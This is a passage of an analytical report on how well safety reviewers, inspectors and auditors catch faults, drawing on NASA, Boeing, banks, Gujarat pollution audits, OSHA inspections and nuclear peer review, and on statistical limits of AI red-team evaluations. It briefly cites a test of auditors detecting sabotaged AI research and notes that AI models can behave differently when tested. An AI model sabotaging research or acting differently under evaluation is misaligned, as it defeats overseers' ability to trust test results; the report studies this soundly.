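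To get a detection rate, the developer also has to count the faults that caused no incident because reviewers caught them. If it fixed 15 of these, the reviewers found 16 of the 21 known faults, or 76%. This rate is probably too high, because some faults the reviewers missed will not have caused an incident yet.

Leaving out problems that were fixed after a reviewer's warning makes the reviewer's detection rate look too low. GAO's figure of 34% for auditors who criticised weak controls in time excludes companies that fixed their controls after a warning and so never had to correct their accounts. The auditors' real detection rate may therefore be higher.

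Hindsight can also make vague warnings look correct. If a reviewer wrote "the safeguards may be vulnerable to novel attacks", almost any later incident will seem to prove her right. Investigators should count a warning only if it was specific and has a date, and ideally the people judging this should not know which warnings came before an incident.

### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

A reviewer can make her warnings easier to check by attaching probabilities to them. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that an independent team will get past a safeguard within 40 hours. A common scoring rule squares the difference between her forecast and the result, which is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. She scores 0.04 if the team succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, and lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time. After a few dozen forecasts, the developer would have a fair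 idea of which reviewers' warnings to take seriously.

The auditors in the Redwood test made this kind of forecast when they estimated the probability that a piece of research was sabotaged. Their median estimate was 54% for sabotaged research and 40% for honest research, a small difference. Shenoy and colleagues also asked researchers to predict the results of six of the honest experiments, and the researchers got only about 40% of the answers fully right. If experts so often mispredict the results of honest research, a surprising result is weak evidence of sabotage.

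Forecasts measure a reviewer's judgement rather than how many faults she catches. She can be right about every fault she thinks of and still overlook most of the faults in a system. Her score can also fall because the developer acted on her warning. If she forecasts a break-in and the developer repairs the safeguard, the break-in never happens. One solution is for her to forecast what would happen to the unrepaired version, and for a second team to then attack a copy of it.

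Scoring works badly for rare disasters. One reviewer might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per release, while another puts it at 1 in 100. After 30 releases with no catastrophe, both will have nearly perfect scores, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

### What a clean record shows about rare disasters

Suppose a developer has made 30 comparable releases without a disaster. If each release had a 9.5% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all 30 safely would be about 5% (0.905³⁰). So we can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below roughly 10% per release. But we can't rule out a risk of 5%, which almost anyone would find unacceptable.

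Dividing 3 by the number of trials without an event gives an approximate upper limit on the risk, so 30 clean releases give a limit of 10%. A developer would need 300 clean releases to show that the risk is below 1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. At one release every 110 days, even 30 would take about nine years. The models would become far more capable in that time, so the early releases would be weak evidence about the latest one.

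A clean record also can't show whether the reviewers deserve the credit, because there may have been no serious faults to catch.

Tests produce far more trials than releases do, but the same rule applies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answer to any of 520 dangerous prompts. The true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, so a million similar requests could produce nearly 6,000 harmful answers. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts would find no harmful answers 59% of the time. It would take about 3,000 prompts to bring that below 5%.

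Even those numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many variations on the same idea, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. In one of Kaur's examples, where prompts come in groups of 25 that are moderately similar, a test is only as informative as one with about 29% as many independent prompts. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

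A skilled expert may still provide better evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur's condition is that the expert's attack usually works on dangerous models and rarely on safe ones. To find out, the expert has to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability, which is another form of planting a fault. If the attack works nine times in ten on that model, its failure on a new model is evidence that the new model lacks the ability. Kaur observes that developers often build models for this kind of test but almost never publish the attack's success rate.

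### Near misses

Near misses are events that could have led to a disaster but didn't, because of luck or another safeguard. They happen more often than disasters, so there are enough of them to count. The theft of METR's credits was one, because the same broken login page could have exposed something far more dangerous.

If 30 releases produced no disasters but 12 near misses, a developer could see within a few years whether a new kind of review had reduced near misses. It could also estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the rate of near misses (12 in 30, or 40%) by the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster. If that chance is 1 in 100, the risk is 0.4% per release, and if it is 1 in 10, the risk is 4%. Nobody knows that chance for AI, so near misses are better for comparing one year with the next than for estimating the risk.

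Even that comparison can mislead, because near misses usually come to light when someone reports them. The number may rise when staff become more honest and fall when managers punish bad news. A developer can partly avoid this by fixing the definition of a near miss and counting from automatic logs. For example, it could count every time a model being tested connects to a computer outside the test.

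The near misses also need to have the same causes as the disaster. A review might halve the number of times that users get past a classifier with simple tricks, yet do nothing to stop a trained biologist who spends three months on the problem. To learn about that risk, the developer would need to count how often skilled testers get through the first few barriers and are stopped only by the last.

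## What have in-house safety reviewers achieved in other industries?

NASA, Boeing and the large American banks have employed in-house reviewers for decades, and each has had a disaster that showed how well or badly in-house review worked. Nobody has run a large randomised trial of it, and most of the evidence comes from accident reports, staff surveys and comparisons between organisations that also differ in other ways.

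### NASA's software reviewers

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission's recommendations led NASA to set up a programme of independent verification and validation (IV&V). Its reviewers check whether a mission's software meets its requirements, including safety requirements. The National Research Council then learned that the company writing the Shuttle's software was also checking it, and in 1988 it recommended giving the checking to people outside the Shuttle programme.

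*NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), a report by the agency's inspector general, states that the programme's reviewers have to be independent of the developers in technical judgement, management and funding. They count as in-house reviewers because the programme belongs to NASA and checks NASA's projects, although 224 of its 273 staff were contractors.

The programme cost $37.5 million in 2013, about a third of which went on buildings and administration. In 2014 NASA picked out 17 projects where software was most likely to fail or would do the most damage if it did, but it could afford to review only 13. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General, the four left out included a satellite for measuring soil moisture and another for relaying communications. Their managers had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. The inspector general also objected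 that NASA's waiver process didn't require them to document the risk properly, which makes it harder to check later whether skipping the review was sensible.

### How much did early discovery save?

Estimates of what these reviewers save usually assume that a mistake costs more to fix the later someone finds it. Suppose the requirements for a rocket give the wrong shutdown temperature for an engine. Fixing this before anyone has written code means changing one number in a document, but fixing it after testing could mean rewriting code and repeating the tests.

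Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, looked at software for updating the Shuttle's settings on launch day. They counted the errors that reviewers found at each stage of development. They had no data on what the fixes cost, so they relied on older estimates, mainly those the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981.

| Stage | Errors the reviewers found | Boehm's relative cost of a fix |
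|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 107 | 1 |
| Preliminary design | 39 | 5 |
| Detailed design | 136 | 10 |
| Coding | 395 | 20 |
| Integration and system testing | 18 | 40 |
| Operation | not tracked | 100 |

Neal and colleagues concluded that the review had reduced costs, but they didn't calculate a total. Multiplying the two columns gives a total of 10,282 units for fixing all 695 errors, where one unit is the cost of a fix at the requirements stage. To estimate the saving, we also have to guess when the developers would have found the same errors without the reviewers. The next table uses four different guesses and an invented price of $100 per unit.

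| Without the reviewers, developers would have found each error | Cost of fixes | Saving | Saving at $100 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the same stage | 10,282 | 0 | $0 |
| one stage later | 21,245 | 10,963 | $1.1 million |
| in integration and system testing | 27,800 | 17,518 | $1.8 million |
| in operation | 69,500 | 59,218 | $5.9 million |

If the review cost $1.5 million (also invented), it lost money under the first two guesses, made a small profit under the third and returned almost four times its cost under the fourth. The reviewers found the same errors in every case, so a defender of the programme can make it look worthwhile by assuming that nobody else would have noticed any of them before launch.

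The cost multipliers are just as uncertain. *Estimating direct return on investment of independent verification and validation* (Dabney, Barber and Ohi, 2004) dealt with the return side of this calculation, while *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated how fast the cost of a fix rises for systems such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. A requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs 3 to 8 units in design, 21 to 78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. The estimated saving from catching one such mistake before launch could therefore differ by a factor of more than 50, depending on which end of the operation range an analyst uses.

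For ordinary software, the cost of a fix may barely rise as a project goes on. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, studied 171 commercial projects and found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. They also traced nearly every claim to the contrary back to Boehm's book or related work, which used data from the 1970s. They cite figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. If a fix cost the same at every stage, every saving in the table above would be zero.

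All 171 projects used the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers had created and promoted. That method might keep late fixes cheap. Commercial projects also rarely involve hardware already in orbit, so Stecklein and colleagues could be right about spacecraft even if Menzies and colleagues are right about most software.

But the main reason to review a spacecraft's software is probably to prevent an error from destroying the mission, rather than to make repairs cheaper. If losing a mission cost $500 million, NASA's reviewers, who cost $37.5 million a year, would pay for themselves by preventing one loss every 13 years. Nobody can tell from the Shuttle data whether they did, because Neal and colleagues had no record of how serious any of the 695 errors were. One of the researchers worked for Intermetrics, the contractor that had done the review, and Intermetrics'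 manager for the project had helped sort the errors by stage.

A comparison with unreviewed software would be more convincing, and NASA has paid for at least two. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes one in which two teams built software and only one had independent reviewers. The reviewed team found faults earlier and removed them faster. But there was only one team of each kind, so the reviewed team may just have had better programmers.

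An earlier comparison, *Methodology evaluation*, gave mixed results. Independent review reduced misunderstandings about requirements, revealed errors sooner and made final testing cheaper, but it didn't reduce the number of design errors or the cost of correcting them. Finding errors earlier didn't make them cheaper to fix here, which casts doubt on estimates of savings that multiply early discoveries by Boehm's numbers.

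Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied the 22 versions of the Shuttle's flight software that NASA released up to 1999. They reaffirmed the value of independent review, but warned that some of the usual measures of finding and repairing defects don't work for software with many releases.

### The Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

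The Challenger commission described a "silent safety" system at NASA, which budget cuts had left short of resources, staff, independence and authority. Because that weakness had already been exposed, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. Instead it found that what remained of a once robust safety programme was under strain, with overconfident managers and engineers who deferred to layers of regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety.

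Money had also become tight again, and NASA cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. That figure covers the whole Shuttle programme, so we can't tell from it how many safety reviewers NASA lost.

The board also worried about who could make exceptions to the rules. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." If the manager who has to meet the launch date can also waive the safety rules, a reviewer's warning may have no effect.

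The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) therefore recommended an independent engineering authority. In the passage that Spaceflight Now reproduces, the board wanted it to have complete control over technical specifications and any waivers. It also wanted an independent safety organisation with direct authority over safety oversight at every level. The board meant these changes to outlast the care people would take after the accident, which killed seven people. It predicted that "That energy will inevitably dissipate over time."

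In late 2003, the projects under review stopped paying for NASA's software reviewers, according to the NASA IV&V Facility's *Mapping Our Progress* (2003). A project manager could therefore no longer save money by asking for less review. The report doesn't link the change to the loss of Columbia earlier that year.

The Shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and every crew came home. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%, and if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67%. NASA also fixed the physical causes of the accident, so even a much longer safe record would not show how much the organisational changes contributed.

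The board's account has a similar weakness. The board could examine one accident in great detail, but it had no comparable agency with stronger safety reviewers to measure NASA against. Managers may have been just as overconfident, and reviewers just as weak, in years when nothing went wrong, but accident investigators seldom study those years.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to examine every new aircraft design fully, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. About 1,400 Boeing employees did this in 2021. They could approve work in the FAA's name and had closer access to the designs than most government inspectors could expect, but they were reviewing their own employer's work.

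People who do the FAA's work can also have conflicting jobs. A Senate Commerce Committee report describes a man named Kucera, who tested GE engines for the FAA and was also responsible for preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, the accidents were tied to a poorly designed flight-control system, and the aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months. In 2016, while Boeing was still developing the plane, an internal review found that about a third of the employees in its safety unit were concerned about interference (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

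This is decent evidence that the reviewers lacked independence, but weaker evidence that this caused the crashes. A survey about pressure doesn't measure how many faults people miss, since engineers may do the job properly despite pressure, or overlook a dangerous design for other reasons. It's also hard to say whether the FAA's own engineers would have done better. To find out, we would need to compare the faults they missed with those the in-house reviewers missed on similar designs.

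The FAA asked Boeing employees about the problem again from May to July 2021. Levin reports that 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* adds that the exercise involved only 32 people, so 35% is about 11 of them. Even if the FAA had picked them at random, the share in the whole unit could plausibly have been from 20% to 52%. These figures are too imprecise to show whether the pressure had risen or fallen since 2016.

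In interviews, employees told the FAA that the pressure wasn't always overt and could come from engineers trying to stay on schedule. "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it," one said. A company could truthfully report that no executive had ever ordered a reviewer to approve anything and still have this kind of pressure.

Boeing could have reported better data, but it didn't release the full results of its 2019 survey of the delegated staff. The survey had a 60% response rate, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, when 30% to 40% is typical for such surveys. The FAA regards annual surveys as one of several safeguards, along with ways for staff to report pressure directly.

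In 2020, Congress passed a law to reform how the FAA certifies aircraft and ordered an expert panel to study Boeing's safety culture. The report came out in February 2024, a month after a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Fortune (2024) reported that bolts holding the door panel had been missing after repairs at Boeing's factory. This was a production fault, so even a perfect design review would not have caught it.

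The panel found that Boeing had made some progress by restructuring the management of its delegated staff, which reduced the opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But staff still feared retaliation for speaking up and were unsure of their mandate, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. Boeing had also told employees to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening.

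A review of Boeing's safety culture made more than 50 recommendations. One, according to Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*, was to investigate safety concerns independently enough that employees could trust they would not suffer for raising them. Boeing had six months to write an action plan and then had to share it with the FAA. Moving reviewers to a different manager seems to have been easier than convincing them that they could displease their employer without being punished.

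### Risk managers at banks

Banks employ risk managers to limit what their colleagues can lend, buy or trade. If traders want to buy another $2 billion of mortgage bonds, for example, a risk manager may tell them that the bank already owns too many. The traders may earn a bonus if the bonds do well, but the risk manager will probably get no credit for preventing a loss.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether strong risk managers make a difference. They collected information by hand on risk management at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks), and scored each company on how strong and independent its risk managers were.

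Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with high scores in 2006, just before the financial crisis, owned fewer mortgage securities without government backing and traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets. The published version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), reports that these companies also had fewer bad loans during the crisis, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better operating results and share returns.

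From 1995 to 2010, banks with a high score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets the next. A risk manager could also reduce risk by blocking every loan, much as an AI reviewer could raise the alarm about every model, but that would reduce profits. The higher returns suggest that strong risk managers didn't simply block everything.

A cautious bank may choose strong risk managers and would have avoided trouble without them. To help address this, Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for differences in size, profits, types of risk, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't adjust for caution that those measures miss.

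They also used fixed effects, a method that compares each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays the same from year to year. If a bank has always been cautious and has always had strong risk managers, its steady record is no evidence of whether the managers matter. But if a bank strengthens its risk management in 2003 and then becomes safer relative to other banks, that counts as evidence that they do.

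Causation could still run the other way, from past risk to present controls. A bank that has just lost a lot of money might hire a stronger risk manager and also cut back on risky loans because it can no longer afford them. Ellul and Yerramilli checked for this kind of feedback and report that their result held.

These steps rule out many other explanations, but not all of them. Suppose a bank appoints a cautious chief executive in 2003. She hires a powerful risk manager and also sells the bank's mortgage bonds, which she never liked. The bank's score would rise and its risk would fall even if the risk manager did nothing. Fixed effects don't solve this problem, because the bank's caution has changed. Using the previous year's score helps little, because she will probably still be cautious the next year. The comparison that uses only the 2006 scores is weaker still, because with one score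 per bank it can't compare a bank with its own past.

*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) raises the same difficulty for the field as a whole. It's unclear what makes a bank's risk managers strong, and the limited evidence suggests that it's how the bank is governed overall.

A change that regulators forced on banks would be a better test than one that banks chose. *Risk governance* comes closer to this by studying US banks after regulators had intervened. Banks whose boards adopted formal limits on risk-taking performed significantly better, and the practice was also linked to the risk of extreme losses. However, some banks may have adopted the limits more willingly than others, and those banks could have been better run anyway.

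### Which features matter?

The clearest numbers are on reviewers' access to documents. Neal and colleagues split the Shuttle software into parts that had followed the normal development process, which gave reviewers documents to read at every stage, and parts that had not. In the first group, 88% of the errors that reviewers found were discovered by the end of design, compared with 25% in the second. This difference is partly automatic, because reviewers can't find an error in a design document they never receive. The percentages also leave out every error the reviewers missed. The figures are therefore good evidence that early access leads to early discovery, but they don't show that it raises the detection rate.

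Boeing's delegated staff had plenty of access, but that was not enough to protect them from pressure. A reporting line outside the project might help. The National Research Council wanted one for NASA's software reviewers, the Columbia board wanted one for the Shuttle's safety staff, and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office is similarly separate from the programmes it tests. The expert panel's praise for Boeing's restructuring also supports the idea. Most of this evidence is informed opinion given after something had gone wrong. Of the four cases, only the banking study compares many organisations whose arrangements were stronger or weaker, and it found an association consistent with independence working.

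Authority probably matters even more, since a warning that nobody acts on has no benefit in the value formula. How much authority reviewers need is less clear. The Columbia board thought reviewers should control waivers, but it based this view on one accident and couldn't test whether such control would also ground shuttles that were safe to fly. Boeing's staff could formally approve or reject work on the FAA's behalf, but some still felt unable to speak freely, and the power to block work does little good if reviewers are afraid to use it.

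The evidence on pay is the weakest. NASA stopped making projects pay for their own software review, which removed an incentive to buy less of it, but there is no good before-and-after measure of what the reviewers caught. That change also concerned who paid for review, not how much reviewers earned. A well-paid risk manager may be more skilled, her colleagues may take her more seriously, or a bank that already takes risk seriously may pay her more. The main banking results use one overall score for strength and independence, so researchers can't use them to tell these explanations apart. They would need to find banks that raised their risk managers' pay without changing their authority or whom they reported to.

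## What have outside inspectors and auditors achieved in other industries?

Researchers have better evidence about outside review than about in-house review, because regulators sometimes choose at random whom to inspect. Careful and careless factories are then equally likely to be inspected.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The auditor spends about a day at the factory in each of three seasons and measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

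An audit firm can't stay with the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify anyone who files a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when proper sampling at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator ignored the reports because it thought they were too unreliable to use, and this led factory owners to go to court to get rid of the audits.

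Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
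- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers made surprise checks on a sample of factories from both groups. The table gives the approximate share of readings over the legal limit.

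| | Auditors reported | Engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 16% | 44% |
| New system | 33% | 39% |

Auditors reported about a third as many violations as the engineers found under the old system, and 86% as many under the new one. Before rounding, the gap between the auditors' and engineers' figures fell from 29 percentage points to 5, so the new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance.

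Advance notice of audits probably doesn't explain the gap under the old system. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day, so an honest auditor might have recorded unusually clean air. But factories under the new system also knew the date, and their auditors' readings came much closer to the engineers'. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. These firms could evidently measure pollution accurately, and did so more often when they had a reason to.

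About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

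The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power for fewer than 10% of violations where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but for more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. In the value formula, the new rules raised the detection rate everywhere, but a warning led to a repair only where the factory had reason to expect a severe penalty.

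Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive. The dollar value they assigned to the harm from pollution may not be right for Gujarat, and they counted only equipment in the cost of reducing pollution.

Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. There were too few factories to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depended on each other. An auditor whose work nobody checks could accept a higher fee and keep inventing readings. If engineers check her work but the factory still hires her, she can win business by being known as lenient. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

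The bonus may have helped. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling from season to season, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, while it stayed flat at the other factories. But the bonus was not randomised separately, and more audit firms joined the scheme that season, so the bonus may not explain all of the rise.

About three in ten factories submitted no audit in a typical year, and the whole package of new rules made no clear difference to that. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors and engineers might have started to collude.

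### Random inspections of workplaces

Gujarat's auditors were private firms that could only report what they found. Government safety inspectors can also issue fines. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had visited at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a visit but didn't get one.

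Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. If both figures are right, the average injury cost about 19% less, so the inspections may have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The researchers found no loss of sales, no harm to credit ratings or company survival, and no effect on jobs or wages.

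Three researchers estimated that random inspections of businesses across the country would save about $6 billion, according to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*. We can't work out the return on a single inspection from that total, but we can from the same researchers' later work on a much larger federal programme.

From 2001 to 2010, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made yearly lists of workplaces with injury rates several times the national average. Many of its local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their lists, so they used software to pick some at random. An inspector arrived without warning, walked through the site looking for hazards and discussed them with the managers.

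Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarizes a study that the foundation supported, covering 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) by 3% over that year and the next three. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, so Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong. The inspections had no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival, which makes the California result on jobs more believable.

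*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect from the same programme, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Much of the difference arises because OSHA didn't follow the lottery exactly. After four years, it had inspected 78% of the workplaces it had chosen and 28% of the others. Because these rates differ by only 50 percentage points, a simple comparison between the two groups captures only about half the effect of an inspection. The two analyses also used different samples and numbers of years.

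An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society $53,529, including medical care, lost wages and lost work at home. The next table combines these figures with both estimates of how many injuries an inspection prevents.

| Estimate | Serious injuries prevented per inspection | Value of preventing them |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Ventures, over four years | 0.8 | $43,000 |
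| Johnson and colleagues, over five years | 2.4 | $128,000 |

At these prices, OSHA's inspections would break even if one in 16 prevented a serious injury. These calculations leave out what employers spent to remove hazards, and the two prices come from different years. But employers would have had to spend more than $39,000 per inspection to cancel out the benefit in the lower estimate.

Employers reported the injuries themselves, so inspections might have led some of them to hide accidents. Johnson and colleagues tested for this by excluding every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor recordkeeping. The estimated effect of being chosen for inspection rose slightly, from about 3.5% to 4%, which is some evidence that hidden injuries don't explain the result.

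They also looked for deterrence and found none. Workplaces with injury rates just high enough to put them on an inspection list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below the cut-off. If the threat of inspection made managers more careful, workplaces just above the cut-off should have had fewer injuries even when no inspector came, but they didn't. However, OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list, and the cut-off changed from year to year. Managers can hardly respond to a threat they don't know about, so this result doesn't rule out deterrence from a review that everybody knows is coming.

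Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. The second method is easier to copy, because an agency can predict where harm will happen without first running a randomised trial of its own inspections.

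### Savings and loans that lost their examiners

In the early 1980s, a regional office of the Federal Home Loan Bank system in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loans (lenders that mostly made mortgages, also known as thrifts). Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and in 1983, after Arkansas's delegation in Congress lost influence, the office had to move to Dallas.

Most of the supervisors refused to go. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the supervision department's 48 employees left, and the two remaining field agents had to oversee almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Hiring replacements was slow. In 1986 the system's chairman sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other parts of the country for six weeks.

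Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared thrifts that had lost most of their supervision with thrifts elsewhere that kept their usual examiners. The rules were the same for both groups and did not change during the period studied. The less supervised thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which gives a lender less protection against losses. They also became more likely to fail.

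Thrifts with short-staffed supervisors also cost more when they failed, partly because those supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. The owners of an insolvent lender have little left to lose, so they may gamble on another risky loan, and the deposit insurance fund pays if the loan goes bad. Even when examiners fail to prevent the original mistake, they can therefore still prevent losses by making sure that someone stops the lender in time.

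This study isn't a randomised trial. Commenting on an earlier draft in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Manela (2018) describes two ways research of this kind can mislead. Supervisors may pay more attention to banks that are already risky, which makes supervision look harmful. A weak local economy could also make lenders riskier while leaving supervisors short of resources.

Examiners left because politicians moved an office, not because of anything the thrifts had done. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in 2017 that the additional risk-taking stopped after outside examiners arrived, and a slump in the local economy wouldn't usually end just then. In a 2018 version of the paper, they also checked otherwise similar lenders under a different supervisor and found none of the same patterns. The move affected only one region, though, so something else peculiar to its thrifts could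 still explain part of the result.

Later research points the same way. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* reports that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. Local supervisors can also grow too friendly with the banks they watch, but if that had been the bigger problem, closing the offices should have made the banks safer.

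Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* studies what happened when examiners stopped visiting banks in person during the COVID-19 pandemic. Banks far from their supervisor's field office took more risk than nearby ones and became less cautious in preparing for loan losses. Shin attributes this to examiners already knowing less about the distant banks, so that they lost more information when the visits stopped. The pandemic may have affected remote places differently in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the move to Dallas.

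### Peer review at nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of outsiders, including staff from other companies' plants, to review how a plant is run. Because these reviewers come from within the industry, they know what a well-run control room looks like. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies accepted INPO's reviews and committed to its standards because they knew that any one company's actions affect them all.

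An international programme of peer reviews that began in 1991 drew on INPO's experience, as *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* recounts. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, reports improvements in worker safety and in measures of risk at American plants.

This record is not enough to isolate the effect of peer review. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how, in the same years, the federal government was tightening its own inspections and safety rules and set new training standards for plant operators. Any of these changes could have made the plants safer. INPO covered the whole industry, so no American plants had all the other reforms but no peer review.

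A safer industry can still have badly run plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group critical of the industry, reports that problems at the LaSalle, Millstone and Sequoyah plants often went undetected or uncorrected for a long time. It points out that a backup pump is of little use if it has been broken for months when the main pump fails. The group also found good performance, and neither a few bad plants nor the industry's overall improvement can prove whether peer review worked.

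A better test may still be possible because INPO's reviewers visit plants at different times. Researchers could compare equipment faults in the months before and after each visit with faults over the same months at plants that had no visit. Since a visit might also reveal old faults, they would need to date each fault by when it began rather than when somebody found it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

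### Which findings apply to AI?

The table compares some of these industries with frontier AI on four conditions that affect how far their results apply to AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| What people inspect | How often does harm happen? | How fast does the technology change? | Is there an agreed standard? | Can it behave differently when tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution | Constantly | Slowly | Yes, a limit for each pollutant | Yes, if the factory knows the date |
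| Workplace safety | About five serious injuries a year at each listed site | Slowly | Yes, detailed rules | Yes, but inspectors arrive unannounced |
| Savings and loans | Losses build up over years | Slowly | Yes, though loans are hard to value | Yes, managers can disguise bad loans |
| Nuclear plants | Minor faults are common, disasters very rare | Slowly | Yes | Staff can prepare for a visit |
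| Aircraft and spacecraft | Disasters are rare | New designs take years | Mostly | Rarely |
| Frontier AI models | Minor incidents are common, and no catastrophe has happened | Within months | Few | Yes, and so can the developer |

Researchers can measure the effect of review only on harm that happens often enough to count. The OSHA study included more than 13,000 workplaces, each with several serious injuries a year, and its main result was still on the edge of statistical significance. There are only a few frontier developers, and the harm people fear most has never happened. To judge how review would affect the risk of a catastrophe, AI researchers have to reason from why it worked elsewhere, as NASA and Boeing had to when they decided how independent their in-house reviewers should be.

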